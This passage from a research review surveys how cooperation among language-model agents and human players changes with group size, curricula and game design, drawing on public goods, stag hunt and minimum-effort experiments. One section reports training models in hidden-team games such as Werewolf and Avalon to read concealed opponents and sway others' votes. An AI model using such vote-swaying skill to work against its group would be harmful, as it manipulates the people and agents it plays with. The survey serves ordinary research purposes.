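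*MoralReason* (2025) objects that the test games were too similar to the training game to establish that the moral strategies generalise. This is a serious objection for curricula, because a model could appear moral across similar payoff tables by following a rule such as "choose the first option". *Pedagogical Games* tests transfer to much less similar tasks. A model trained with moral rewards on purely numerical games took up to 35% fewer harmful actions in interactive environments with unrelated content, but only when the training used repeated public goods games. Designers therefore cannot assume that any cooperative game will produce this transfer.

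### Training with more than two players

SPIRAL, MARSHAL, STRATAGEM, Advantage Alignment and the moral-reward experiments of Tennant and colleagues all train with two players. Yuan and colleagues leave larger groups to future work, as do Piche and colleagues. *Pedagogical Games* includes public goods games, which normally have more than two players.

In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) trained models in larger groups, on games such as Avalon and Werewolf, where some players secretly belong to an opposing side and everyone talks and votes in public. In most of the experiments, the model in training controlled one player and frozen language models controlled the rest. Freezing the other players keeps them from changing, as it did with the older robots in the pellet-collecting task, but the group never learns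 together.

With a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, training was erratic. In Werewolf, the average reward peaked at about 0.88 and ended near 0.38. In Avalon it rose from 0.23 to 0.39, and in Secret Hitler, where elections and policies leave clearer evidence about the hidden teams, it ended at 0.63. A single win or loss gives little information about which remark or vote in a long discussion caused it.

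Rewards for a specific skill worked better. When Zhang and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5-7B for working out who was on which side in Avalon, its accuracy rose from about 55% to 78%. The training also changed how the model used evidence, as its scores for identifying the hidden players in Werewolf show (1 is perfect):

| Evidence available | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| One day of discussion | 0.42 | 0.53 |
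| Two days | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| Three days | 0.34 | 0.75 |

After training, the model performed better as it received more information, whereas before it had performed worse. Longer histories had reduced cooperation in untrained models, so it would be worth testing whether similar training could prevent this.

Models also learned to influence other players' votes, but only when the reward measured that influence directly, and less reliably than they learned to read other players. Zhang and colleagues then trained all the players on one side together, rewarding both skills and using the win rate only for evaluation. This improved play in full games. These are gains in skill rather than in willingness to cooperate, because the training covered hidden adversaries as well as honest players, and an agent that can influence votes can do so for or against the group.

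The largest trained system of this kind comes from industry. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey that draws on a technical report by the Chinese company Moonshot, the company used reinforcement learning to train the orchestrator of its Kimi K2.5 model, the part that divides a task among sub-agents. A swarm can have up to 100 sub-agents and take 1,500 coordinated steps. The reward has three parts:

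r_perf + λ₁ r_parallel + λ₂ r_finish.

The three terms concern performance, parallel work and finishing. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ change in stages during training (annealing). A separate measure of "critical steps" penalises an orchestrator for starting sub-agents whose work does not speed anything up.

This is staged training, but the stages change the reward rather than the number of agents. It resembles the fading exploration rewards in the method by Bansal and others. The sub-agents also work on one task for one user, so they have no conflict of interest to overcome. The survey calls K2.5 the most openly documented industrial case it found, but the public material is not enough to reproduce the training. Moonshot reports up to 300 sub-agents and 4,000 steps for the later K2.6, but the survey treats these figures as describing how the system runs, not how the company trained it.

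## Why is cooperation harder to keep in larger groups, and does slow growth help?

Adding players to a social dilemma can change what everyone gains by cooperating. The size of the change depends on which parts of the game the designer holds constant.

### Two ways to enlarge a public goods game

In a public goods game with n players and a multiplier of r, a player gets back r/n tokens for each token they contribute. Economists call this the marginal per capita return, shortened here to "personal return". With r = 1.6, it is 0.4 for four players and 0.1 for sixteen. Keeping it at 0.4 with sixteen players would require a multiplier of 6.4.

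| | 4 players | 16 players, same multiplier | 16 players, same personal return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier | 1.6 | 1.6 | 6.4 |
| Personal return per token | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Net cost to the giver per token | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Payoff each if all contribute 20 tokens | 32 | 32 | 128 |
| Payoff each if nobody contributes | 20 | 20 | 20 |

If the multiplier stays the same as the group grows, contributing costs each player 50% more, while the gain from full cooperation doesn't change. If the personal return stays the same instead, the cost doesn't change, but the gain from full cooperation rises from 12 tokens per player to 108. These are different experiments, and neither isolates the effect of group size.

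A third option is to hold constant both what a cooperator gives up and what the group gains in total. Nosenzo, Quercia and Sefton (2013), in *Cooperation in Small Groups*, describe prisoner's dilemma experiments from the 1970s that did this with groups of two to nine people. Cooperation was lower in the larger groups.

### Doubt, patience and slips

In the stag hunt, the problem is trust. With the same payoffs as before (10 for a successful stag hunt, 3 for a hare) and n − 1 other players who each join independently with probability p, hunting stag is the better choice only if 10pⁿ⁻¹ is more than 3, or

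p > 0.3^(1/(n−1)).

The threshold rises from 0.30 for two players to 0.67 for four and 0.92 for sixteen. If each player is 90% reliable, hunting stag earns an average of 9 points with one partner and 7.3 with three. With fifteen partners it earns only 2.1, less than hunting hare, so joining the stag hunt becomes a mistake even though each player is as reliable as before.

In a repeated public goods game, the future can make up for the temptation to free-ride. Take a multiplier of 2, and let each player either contribute one token per round or keep it. If everyone contributes, each player earns 2 per round. A player who keeps the token for one round gains 1 − 2/n. Suppose the others then retaliate permanently by never contributing again. Everyone earns 1 per round from then on, so the defector loses 1 in every later round. If δ is the probability that the game continues after each round, the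 expected number of later rounds is δ/(1 − δ). Contributing is therefore worthwhile if

δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 1 − 2/n, which is the same as δ ≥ (n − 2)/(2(n − 1)).

The required δ, often called patience, is 0.33 for four players and 0.49 for 64, and it never exceeds 0.5. By this measure, large groups are only slightly worse off. If the designer fixed the personal return at 0.5 instead of fixing the multiplier at 2, 64 players would need a δ of only 0.016, because each would have much more to lose.

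This calculation assumes that nobody makes mistakes. If each player accidentally fails to contribute in 1% of rounds, someone defects in 4% of rounds with four players (1 − 0.99⁴) and in 47% with 64 players (1 − 0.99⁶⁴). If players retaliate permanently, the first slip ends cooperation, on average in about the 25th round with four players and the second with 64.

Slips also raise the patience players need, because cooperation now continues into the next round only if the game continues and nobody has slipped. The chance of both is δ × 0.99ⁿ, and this product must reach the old threshold. For four players, the required δ rises only from 0.33 to 0.35. For 64 players it rises from 0.49 to 0.94, and with 71 or more players no δ is high enough. A large group therefore needs a milder response, such as ignoring a single missing contribution. But a deliberate free-rider can then escape punishment,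 because the others cannot tell one defection from one accident.

### People in larger public goods games

*Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision* (Isaac and Walker, 1988) compared groups of 4 and 10 people at personal returns of 0.3 and 0.75. Its data also allow a comparison of group sizes at a fixed multiplier, since 4 × 0.75 and 10 × 0.3 both equal 3. *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods* (Isaac, Walker and Williams, 1994) extended the design to groups of 40 and 100. *The Logic of Collective Action Revisited* (Weimann, Brosig-Koch and colleagues) linked four German laboratories to run groups of 60 and 100 at personal returns as low as 0.02. Nosenzo and colleagues tested smaller groups, including pairs and trios.

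All four experiments lasted ten rounds. The table shows the average share of their tokens that people contributed.

| Experiment | Held fixed | Smaller group | Larger group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isaac and Walker | Personal return, 0.3 | 4 people: 13% | 10 people: 29% |
| Isaac and Walker | Personal return, 0.75 | 4 people: 50% | 10 people: 46% |
| Isaac and colleagues | Personal return, 0.3 | 4 people: 18% | 100 people: 40% |
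| Isaac and colleagues | Personal return, 0.75 | 4 people: 43% | 100 people: 38% |
| Nosenzo and colleagues | Personal return, 0.3 | 4 people: 11% | 8 people: 23% |
| Weimann and colleagues | Personal return, 0.04 | 60 people: 20% | 100 people: 23% |
| Isaac and Walker | Multiplier, 3 | 4 people: 50% | 10 people: 29% |
| Isaac and colleagues | Multiplier, 3 | 4 people: 43% | 10 people: 26% |
| Weimann and colleagues | Multiplier, 2 | 8 people: 27% | 100 people: 13% |
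| Isaac and colleagues | Multiplier, 30 | 40 people: 39% | 100 people: 40% |

When the personal return was fixed, larger groups gave more if the return was low and about the same if it was high. When the multiplier was fixed at 2 or 3, larger groups gave roughly half as much. The exception was a multiplier of 30, at which full cooperation would have given everyone thirty times their money. Even the lower of the two personal returns was 0.3 in that case.

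Weimann and colleagues conclude that large groups can provide a public good as well as small ones, because 100 people with a personal return of 0.04 per euro contributed gave about as much as 8 people with a return of 0.25. But the multiplier, which is the whole group's return per euro, was 4 in the large groups and only 2 in the small ones. When both had a multiplier of 2, the groups of 100 gave half as much as the groups of 8, and by the last round they were giving 4% of their money, compared with 13%. People in these groups of 100 still gave 32% of their money in the first round, even though their personal return was 0.02, so each euro contributed cost the giver 98 cents.

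Missed rounds may explain part of the difference between the groups of four and the groups of 100 in the 1994 experiment. Most groups played over several weeks for extra course credit, and the software recorded a contribution of zero for any student who missed a round. At the low return, up to 60% of students in the groups of four missed the later rounds, compared with 35 to 45% in the groups of 100. Attendance cannot explain why large groups gave so much, because Isaac and colleagues also ran three single-session groups of 40 for cash, and these gave even more.

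Nosenzo and colleagues offer the best clue to what changes in a larger group. At a return of 0.75, people in groups of two, three, four and eight all began by contributing about 75% of their tokens. Contributions then fell faster in the larger groups, and over the whole game pairs gave the most and groups of eight the least. One explanation they discuss is the "bad apple" effect, in which one committed free-rider can end a group's cooperation because many people cooperate only while others do. If 10% of people are free-riders, 19% of pairs contain at least one, but 57% of groups of eight do. At a return of 0.3, contributions start low and cannot fall far, and the larger total benefit to others in a bigger group seems to matter more.

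Punishment did a lot of damage among language models, but it seems to work for people in large groups as well as small ones. Xu, Cadsby and colleagues (2021) compared groups of 4 and 40 with the same personal return and found that the option to punish raised efficiency more in the groups of 40.

These results suggest that a curriculum should raise the number of players and lower the personal return in separate stages, so that the designer can tell which change caused any collapse in cooperation.

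### Growing a group from two to twelve

None of these public goods experiments grew a group. Weber (2006), in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, did so with a relative of the stag hunt called the minimum-effort game. Each player picks a number from 1 to 7 and earns

$0.20 + $0.20 × (lowest number in the group) − $0.10 × (own number).

Each player earns 90 cents if everyone picks 7 and 30 cents if everyone picks 1. A player who picks 7 when somebody else picks 1 loses 30 cents. Nobody gains by picking a lower number than the rest, so the only obstacle to everyone picking 7 is doubt about what the others will do. If each of the others picks either 7 or 1, picking 7 has a higher expected payoff than picking 1 only when the chance that they all pick 7 is above one half. With eleven others choosing independently, each must have about a 94% chance of picking 7.

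In earlier experiments that Weber collected, 86% of pairs had reached the best outcome by the fifth round, compared with 18% of groups of three and none of the groups of six or more. By then, at least one player in every group of eight or more was choosing 1.

Weber assembled twelve students per session. In five control sessions, all twelve played from the start. In twelve other sessions, two students played for several rounds and the rest joined on a schedule that everyone had seen in advance, nearly always one at a time. In nine of these sessions, the newcomers had watched from the start and knew the lowest number in every earlier round, and the players knew this. In the other three, the newcomers waited in another room and learned nothing about the earlier rounds.

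| How the group reached 12 people | Lowest number picked, fourth round with 12 people |
|---|---|
| Started with 12 (5 sessions) | 1, 1, 1, 1, 4 |
| Grew, with informed newcomers (9 sessions) | 1, 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 5, 7, 7 |
| Grew, with uninformed newcomers (3 sessions) | 1, 1, 1 |

The control group that was still at 4 later fell to 1. By contrast, three of the groups with informed newcomers played the best outcome for at least two rounds at full size, which no group that large had managed in the earlier experiments. There were few sessions, and if each counts as one observation, the advantage of informed growth over starting large would arise by chance a little under 10% of the time. The advantage is more believable than that figure alone implies because large groups had failed in the earlier experiments.

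Weber's model of the game explains why the newcomers' knowledge matters. In each round, a player moves part of the way from their own last number towards the group's last minimum, plus some random variation that reflects doubt about the others. This variation shrinks as the group gains shared experience. It keeps shrinking when an informed newcomer joins, because they also move towards the last minimum. An uninformed newcomer picks as if the game were new, and because everyone knows this, the variation grows for the whole group. More variation means a lower result in a game where the lowest number counts, and in the uninformed sessions the minimum had reached 1 by the time the group had eight members. No single person caused this, since at least six of the ten newcomers in each session picked a number below 7 on entry.

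Slow growth with informed newcomers also failed in several ways:

- Three of the nine groups had already dropped to 1 when the twelfth person joined, and a fourth dropped soon afterwards. All four had been above 1 with nine members, so growth delayed the collapse without preventing it.
- Growth itself was the dangerous moment. Of the 34 drops in the minimum across all the growing groups, 24 came in a round when somebody joined.
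- One group learned to expect the damage. Its minimum fell by one when newcomers joined, and several members began to lower their own numbers in anticipation.
- In a companion experiment, Weber let one participant act as manager and decide when to add people. All four managers grew their groups too fast and the minimum fell. Two of them started again more slowly and reached twelve people with minimums of 6 and 7.

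The last two cases suggest that a curriculum should add players only after cooperation has been steady for a while, and should return to a smaller group if cooperation drops. Otherwise, after repeated failed expansions, the group may learn to expect later ones to fail too. Some automatic schedules for robot and StarCraft teams already use similar thresholds, but base them on skill rather than cooperation.

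Letting people choose their group members may work better than controlling how fast the group grows. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2017), in *Efficient Large‐Size Coordination via Voluntary Group Formation*, let people leave groups and let groups merge, in a version of the game where larger groups could earn more. Large, efficient groups emerged in most communities, growing from small "seed" groups that set a norm of maximum effort. Strobel, Riedl and Rohde let players exclude others as partners, and effort stayed at the maximum even with 24 people. Both methods let cooperators avoid people who put in little effort, which a fixed schedule of newcomers does not.

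### Starting with a coordination game

A curriculum can also change the game while the players stay the same. Camerer and Knez (2000), in *Increasing Cooperation in Prisoner's Dilemmas by Establishing a Precedent of Efficiency*, tested the order that the language-model curriculum left out. Pairs of students played five rounds of a minimum-effort game, then five rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. In both games, players chose a number from 1 to 7. In the prisoner's dilemma, raising that number by one cost a player 10 cents and gave the partner 20. A control group played the prisoner's dilemma twice.

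All 24 students who started with the coordination game were picking 7 by its second round. In the first round of the prisoner's dilemma, 71% of them picked 7, compared with 15% of the control group at the start of their first prisoner's dilemma and 30% at the start of their second. The coordination game also changed expectations, since 20 of the 24 students guessed that their partner would pick 7.

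The effect faded quickly. By the fifth round, only 9 of the 24 students (38%) still picked 7, though this was still more than the 2 of 20 (10%) in the control group. Cooperation usually drops in the last round of a game with a known end, and this game had only five rounds.

The effect also depended on labels. In another version, Camerer and Knez reduced the prisoner's dilemma to three choices, numbered 1 to 3, so "7" was no longer an option. The coordination game then raised first-round cooperation to only 50%, compared with 29% and 42% for the control group's two games, and the difference could easily be due to chance. By the last round, the students who had started with the coordination game were cooperating less than the control group (18% against 38%). This control group came from a different university, so the comparison is less reliable than the one with seven choices.

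The students may therefore have mostly carried over a number and an expectation that others would pick it too. This transfer would be shallow, but a designer could use it by keeping the names of the moves the same from stage to stage. Cooperation might then carry over even if the names are neutral, such as the A and B that Piche and colleagues used.

The same experiment included a small test of growth. One of the seven groups that started the coordination game as trios reached the best outcome. Four other trios started as pairs and added a newcomer who knew the pair's history, and all four reached the best outcome in every round. In a three-person prisoner's dilemma afterwards, 75% of the players from the grown trios picked 7 at first, compared with 29% of the others. By the last round, the figures were 25% and zero. The grown trios had also played five more rounds together, so growth may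 not explain the whole difference.

Success in the first game seems to matter more than having played it. Camerer and Knez report a study by Ahn and others in which people played eight stag hunts before a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Those whose stag hunts had all ended well cooperated 65% of the time, compared with 16% for those whose stag hunts had all ended badly. A designer should therefore check that agents have succeeded at an early coordination stage before moving them on.

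### Habits that outlast the game

Peysakhovich and Rand (2016), in *Habits of Virtue*, tested whether a prisoner's dilemma can be a good first stage if its rules reward cooperation. Students played about 50 rounds with a series of partners. The game had two versions, and in both, each player earned 4 points for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. In the first version, each game had a 7/8 chance of continuing after every round, and defecting against a cooperator earned 5 points. Defecting therefore gained 1 point but risked losing 3 points per round for an expected seven more rounds. In the second, the chance of continuing was 1/8 and defecting against a cooperator earned 6 points, so defecting gained 2 points for an expected later loss of less than half a point. Students mostly learned to cooperate in the first version and to defect in the second.

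The students then played one-shot games with strangers. In a game where they could share money with a passive recipient, those from the cooperative version gave 22.7% and those from the other version gave 9.5%. In an online repeat, where the recipients had taken no part in the earlier games, the figures were 27.4% and 16.5%. The habit learned in pairs also carried over to groups of four, where students from the cooperative version contributed more to a public goods game with a multiplier of 1.6. The language models' target game has the same group size and multiplier.

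In a second experiment, students from the cooperative version spent more on punishing selfish behaviour. Students from the other version showed some sign of punishing people who had contributed at least as much as they had, though this could be chance. If the pattern is real, an early stage that teaches defection could also make a later punishment stage more destructive.

No group skipped the first stage, so the experiment cannot show whether the cooperative version raised generosity or the other version lowered it. If only the other version has an effect, the best a curriculum designer can do is avoid it.

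The habits may also be short-lived. Peysakhovich and Rand cite two studies in which people moved from repeated games that supported cooperation to games that did not, and some cooperation carried over but quickly faded. They argue that even a brief effect can have lasting consequences if the next game can settle into either cooperation or defection, because it sets where the group starts. That favours following a successful early stage with a long game that can sustain cooperation, and leaving short and one-shot games until later.

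### From students to agents

Growth could be easier or harder with agents than with students. The clearest advantage is that a designer can control what newcomers know. In Long and colleagues' curriculum, each new agent is a copy of a trained one, so it starts with that agent's policy as well as knowledge of the group's past. A language-model agent can receive the full record in its prompt. But in Weber's successful groups, everyone also knew that the newcomers had seen the record. To reproduce that, a designer would also have to tell the existing agents what the newcomers had seen.

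Copies of one model also violate the arithmetic's assumption that players decide independently. If sixteen copies receive the same prompt and always make the same choice, the threshold in the stag hunt is 0.30, the same as for a pair. A 1% slip rate then disrupts 1% of rounds instead of 15%, although every copy slips at once. Groups of different models are closer to the independent case and to Weber's students.

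People in laboratory experiments already have a lifetime of experience dealing with others. An agent trained by reinforcement learning from random weights has none, so an early stage may shape its behavior more deeply than 20 minutes of play can shape a student's. A language model has learned from a great deal of text, probably including accounts of these games. It may defect in a short prisoner's dilemma because textbooks recommend it, regardless of what happened in the previous stage.

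Deliberation may also affect what carries over. In Peysakhovich and Rand's first experiment, the carry-over appeared among the 65 students who got at least one of three trick questions wrong, but not reliably among the 31 who answered all three correctly. They take this as evidence that habits carry over through intuition and that careful thought overrides them. Language models often write out their reasoning before each move, and in Liu and colleagues' experiments this frequently lowered cooperation. If language models resemble the students in this respect, a cooperative early stage would have the least effect on agents that reason the most, unless it also gave them a reason to cooperate that still applies in the next game.

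## Does cooperation among language models survive in larger groups?

Most of the evidence comes from language models with no training on the games they played. Researchers put the same models into groups of different sizes and compare the results. A curriculum would instead train agents in a small group and then test them in a large one, as researchers have done with robots and StarCraft units. No study up to December 2026 appears to have done this with language models. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) comes closest, with a small training experiment that mixed groups of 2 to 17 players from the start.

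Cooperation can fall in a larger group because incentives weaken, because more players have to coordinate, or because the model has a disposition, such as always contributing an equal share, that suits a small group better. Higher payoffs for cooperating would help with weak incentives but not with the other two problems.

### Strategies written as code

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested social dilemmas with 4, 16, 64 and 256 players. Each model described a strategy in words and then turned it into a short Python program, and the programs played the games, because asking a model for every player's every move would have been slow and expensive. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, all small, inexpensive and set to low reasoning effort.

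Half the prompts asked for a "Collective" strategy, using words such as "altruistic" or "prosocial", and half for a "Selfish" one, using words such as "opportunistic". Each model wrote 512 programs per attitude for each of three games, 9,216 in all. The games last 20 rounds, and in each round every player either cooperates or defects:

- In the public goods game, a cooperator contributes one token, and the multiplier is 2.
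- In the collective-risk game, everyone receives 2 points if at least half the players give up 1 point each.
- In the common-pool game, players harvest a stock that grows back. A defector takes twice as much as a cooperator, and if everyone defects in the same round, the stock is gone for good.

Players cannot send messages. They learn how many others cooperated in the last round but not which ones, so they cannot reward or punish anyone in particular.

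In all three games, one player's choice also matters less in a larger group. The multiplier in the public goods game stays at 2, so a player's own return on a contributed token falls from 0.5 with four players to 0.03 with 64. In the collective-risk game, if each of the other players contributes with probability one half, the chance that one more contribution decides the outcome is 38% with four players and 10% with 64. In the common-pool game, a lone defector shrinks a full stock by 16% by the next round in a group of four, but by less than 1% in a group of 64. The results therefore combine the effects of group size and weaker incentives.

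Willis and colleagues first ran every program against all possible sequences of opponents' moves in a four-player, seven-round game. The table shows how often the programs cooperated, with the Collective figure before the Selfish one.

| Model | Public goods | Collective risk | Common pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68% / 8% | 79% / 19% | 51% / 28% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 39% / 14% | 70% / 22% | 33% / 12% |
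| GPT-5.4 Mini | 67% / 9% | 91% / 24% | 67% / 15% |

All three models followed the prompts, but Gemini's "Collective" programs were more cautious. In the public goods game, its typical Collective program behaved much like one that cooperates only if all three other players cooperated in the previous round. Claude's and GPT's typically cooperated if roughly one other player had.

### Mixing selfish and collective players

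The researchers then filled groups with different mixtures of one model's Collective and Selfish programs. They scored each group's total payoff from 0% for the worst possible result to 100% for the best. In the public goods game, this score equals the share of cooperative moves.

Cooperation collapsed in Claude's and GPT's groups in that game when the Collective share was around 40%. GPT's typical Collective program cooperates in round one and continues only while at least half the group cooperates, whereas its typical Selfish program starts by defecting. So if fewer than half the players are Collective, too few cooperate in round one, and everybody defects from then on. GPT's groups with a Selfish majority scored close to zero. Gemini's groups did well even when all the programs were Selfish, because more of those programs started by cooperating.

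Willis and colleagues cite group size as a factor in the other two games but not in this one. That makes sense for rules like GPT's, which depend on a fraction of the group rather than a number of players.

The collective-risk game turns out best when exactly half the players contribute, so groups made up only of Collective programs wasted points by contributing too much. To do well, Claude's groups needed about 40% Collective programs, GPT's about 45% and Gemini's about 50%. When most programs were Selfish, results worsened faster in larger groups.

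Chance alone would produce this pattern. If each player pays with probability 0.4, four players reach the threshold 52% of the time, but 64 players do so only about 7% of the time, because the share who pay in a large group is rarely far from 40%. If the probability is 0.6, the larger group does better, with 64 players succeeding about 96% of the time and four players 82%.

Gemini's common-pool programs are the clearest example of strategies that worked in small groups and failed in large ones. With four players, they achieved good results in every mixture. With 64, they reached only 50% even when every program in the group was Collective, so selfish members cannot explain the failure. Good results were possible in the larger game, since Claude's and GPT's Collective programs did well at every size. The most likely cause is the disposition that Gemini wrote into its programs, which cooperated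 in only a third of the situations in the four-player test. Willis and colleagues do not trace the failure to particular rules, but the programs are readable, so anyone could look for them.

### When users copy whoever earns more

In a last experiment, Willis and colleagues simulated 512 users, each with one of the three models and one of the two attitudes. In every generation, each user's program played four games in random groups. The user then compared results with one random other user and copied that user's model and attitude with probability

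1 / (1 + e^(−d)),

where d is the other user's payoff minus their own, on a scale from 0 to 1. A user copies someone who earned 0.1 more with probability 52.5%. This is a weak bias, but it acted over 2,000 generations. The table shows averages over the last 100.

| | Public goods | Collective risk | Common pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score, groups of 4 | 65% | 57% | 91% |
| Score, groups of 64 | 4% | 23% | 15% |
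| Collective users, groups of 4 | 40% | 18% | 56% |
| Collective users, groups of 64 | 11% | 9% | 19% |
| Most common users, groups of 64 | GPT Selfish, 65% | GPT Selfish, 80% | Claude Selfish, 38% |

Cooperation almost disappeared in the groups of 64. Their score of 23% in the collective-risk game is slightly below the 24% that a group of that size gets if nobody ever pays. Zero is the score for the worst result, which is to fall one payment short. In the common-pool game, the share of users with Gemini was 84% in groups of four and 19% in groups of 64, which is consistent with the failure of its programs in large groups.

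Willis and colleagues suggest that luck preserves cooperation in small groups. If half the users are Collective, one in eight Collective players in groups of four will have only Collective partners and earn a lot. With 63 partners, this practically never happens. One of their checks casts doubt on this explanation. When each user played 16 games per generation instead of four, which averages out lucky groupings, the score in groups of four barely changed (63%, down from 65%, in the public goods game).

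Weaker incentives to cooperate may explain more. In a group of 64, a player gains more by defecting in the public goods game, and the other players see only one opponent in 63 defect. In a group of four, they see one in three defect, so some of their programs will stop cooperating. To test this explanation, researchers could rerun the simulation with a multiplier of 32 for 64 players, which would keep the personal return at 0.5.

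A population can grow without its groups getting larger, and the two kinds of growth can have opposite effects. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) kept every group at six players in another collective-risk game. Each player starts with 40 units and puts 0, 2 or 4 into a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ends below 120, a catastrophe destroys everyone's savings with a known probability.

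A simulation of imitation in populations of 6 and 30 agents used payoffs from real games between five models. With only six agents, imitation favoured Qwen3-235B, which gave the least relative to the others in its group. Under the rules, two players in the same group face the same catastrophe, so whoever gave less has more left. At a 90% risk, the groups that imitation favoured reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% for models chosen at random. With 30 agents mixing in groups of six, agents could also copy members of more successful groups. Imitation then favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite at moderate and high risk, and groups made up only of that model always reached the target. This change in the favoured model appeared in populations as small as seven or eight agents.

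### Habits that ignore the stakes

Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite succeeded without weighing the risk. When all six players were copies of it, almost every copy contributed exactly 2 units per round, whether the risk was 10% or 100%. Three of the other four models also contributed about the same amount at low and high risk. Four of the five models contributed even when the risk was zero and contributing helped nobody.

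Much of this habit depends on the prompt. Huynh and colleagues took a neutral prompt and added that only the player's own cash mattered. At zero risk, Claude Haiku 4.5's average contribution over the game then fell from 18.0 units to 0.3, and Gemini's from 19.9 to 1.4. At a 10% risk, both still paid about 20 units, although paying nothing and accepting the risk would have left the group with more on average.

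A fixed habit could help cooperation survive in a larger group, since a model that ignores incentives will not react when they weaken. But if six players each contribute exactly 2 units per round, they only just reach the target of 120, so one missed contribution makes the group fail. Qwen3-235B often contributes nothing in the last round. When one Qwen agent joined five Gemini agents, they reached the target in only 11 of 30 games. Groups of Claude Haiku 4.5 or Grok 4.20 could still reach it with the same partner because they contributed more than their share. A larger group is more likely to include at least one such partner, so a curriculum that adds players might need to teach agents to contribute more than their share.

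A single agent can also change the result when agents share a resource. *Social Priors* (2026) reports this for a simulated fishery, where the researchers replaced one of five agents with a version trained to be more prosocial or antisocial.

### Coordinating when nobody gains by cheating

Maini and colleagues' game removes the incentive problem. Each player names a number, and the group wins when the numbers add up to a hidden target. After each round, everyone learns whether the total was too high or too low, and in half the games also by how much. Players cannot communicate or see one another's numbers. The researchers compared language models with people from an earlier experiment. The table shows the average number of rounds needed when players knew the exact error and the models wrote out their reasoning. Unsolved games count as 15 rounds, the maximum.

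| Players | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 | DeepSeek-V3 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–3 | 4.3 | 5.0 | 5.4 | 9.0 | 10.3 |
| 4–7 | 8.7 | 8.4 | 8.1 | 13.7 | 14.6 |
| 10–17 | 11.1 | 12.0 | 12.9 | 15.0 | 14.8 |

Larger groups of both people and models took longer. The two DeepSeek models performed similarly to people, but Gemini never solved a game of this kind with ten or more players. These are old models, and only four sessions had groups that large.

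People and models also played differently. When the total was 10 too low, groups of people typically raised it by about 7.7 and groups of models by about 13.9. As the total neared the target, people increasingly kept their numbers, whereas models went on switching. In the large groups, 19% of people kept one number for an entire game, which in effect made the group smaller for everybody else. Only 4% of people did this in the small groups, and no model did it in a group of any size.

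Overreaction causes larger errors in larger groups. If ten players learn that the total is 25 too low and each adds 25, the new total is 225 too high. This may be why exact feedback helped people but often made models slower. In groups of four to seven, Llama needed 14.6 rounds with exact feedback and 10.0 with feedback that gave only the direction of the error.

Maini and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-14B to switch less by rewarding it for keeping its choice and giving a sensible explanation, rather than for solving the game. The model did switch less, but the training would also prevent success if taken too far, because a group in which nobody switches can never correct its total.

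### Large groups agree, but on what?

Agreement can become more predictable as a group grows. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) studied a game in which agents are paired at random and each chooses one of two words. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five meetings. There are only 1,365 possible memories, so the researchers measured how likely a model was to choose each word given each memory. This let them simulate very large populations without running the model again.

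In small populations, a few lucky early matches could decide which word everybody adopted. In medium-sized ones, the outcome depended on both luck and a bias towards one of the words, and some runs took a long time to settle. Above a critical size, every population that reached agreement chose the same word. This critical size ranged from 2 for one word pair with Llama 3.1 to about 10,000 for another with Qwen's QwQ-32B. For two word pairs, large Llama populations often failed to agree.

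A group may settle on a different word from the one its agents prefer individually. A single Llama agent choosing between "straight" and "gay" preferred "straight", but populations of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Testing a few agents can therefore lead to a wrong prediction about a larger group, even when all the agents are copies of one model.

The starting point can matter as well. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, showed agents a list of everyone else's opinions and asked them to pick one of two. For nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, the probability of picking the first option nearly always fitted

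P(m) = ½ × {1 + tanh[β(m + h)]}.

Here m is the first option's lead, from −1 if all the other agents oppose it to +1 if they all favor it. The number β measures how strongly the agent follows the majority, and h measures its own preference for the first option. With β = 2 and h = 0.2, an agent picks the first option 69% of the time when the others are evenly split, but 8% of the time when nine-tenths of them oppose it. At this β, the theory predicts that a group can get stuck on the option it would normally reject if h is below about 0.27.

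De Marzo and colleagues used 50 agents in most of their main experiments, but they also varied the group size from 20 to 500 for three models and three pairs of opinions. As the groups grew, the majority's influence stayed the same or increased slightly, while the agents' own preferences tended to weaken. Larger groups may therefore be somewhat more likely to get stuck on a majority opinion, although these tests measured how individual agents responded to longer lists of opinions, not whole discussions among 500 agents.

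"Misaligned" here means the opposite of what the group would choose if it started evenly split. The opinions range from climate change to tea and coffee, so the group's usual choice is not always the correct one. Conformity could be useful in a curriculum, because newcomers who see a small group cooperating may join in. But agents give up nothing by stating an opinion, so these results do not show that newcomers would follow a cooperative majority in a public goods game, where contributing means giving up some of their own payoff.

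### Changing partners, contracts and mediators

Agents in a large population may also keep meeting strangers, which makes it harder to return a favour. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, in three two-player social dilemmas and a three-player public goods game. It varied whether partners changed and what arrangements the agents could make, but did not vary group size. In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column shows the average after a simulation in which models that earned more gradually replaced the others.

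| Arrangement | Average payoff | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| A single game | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repeated games, same partners | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| New partners, with their recent record | 0.32 | – |
| New partners, with a longer chain of records | 0.23 | – |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

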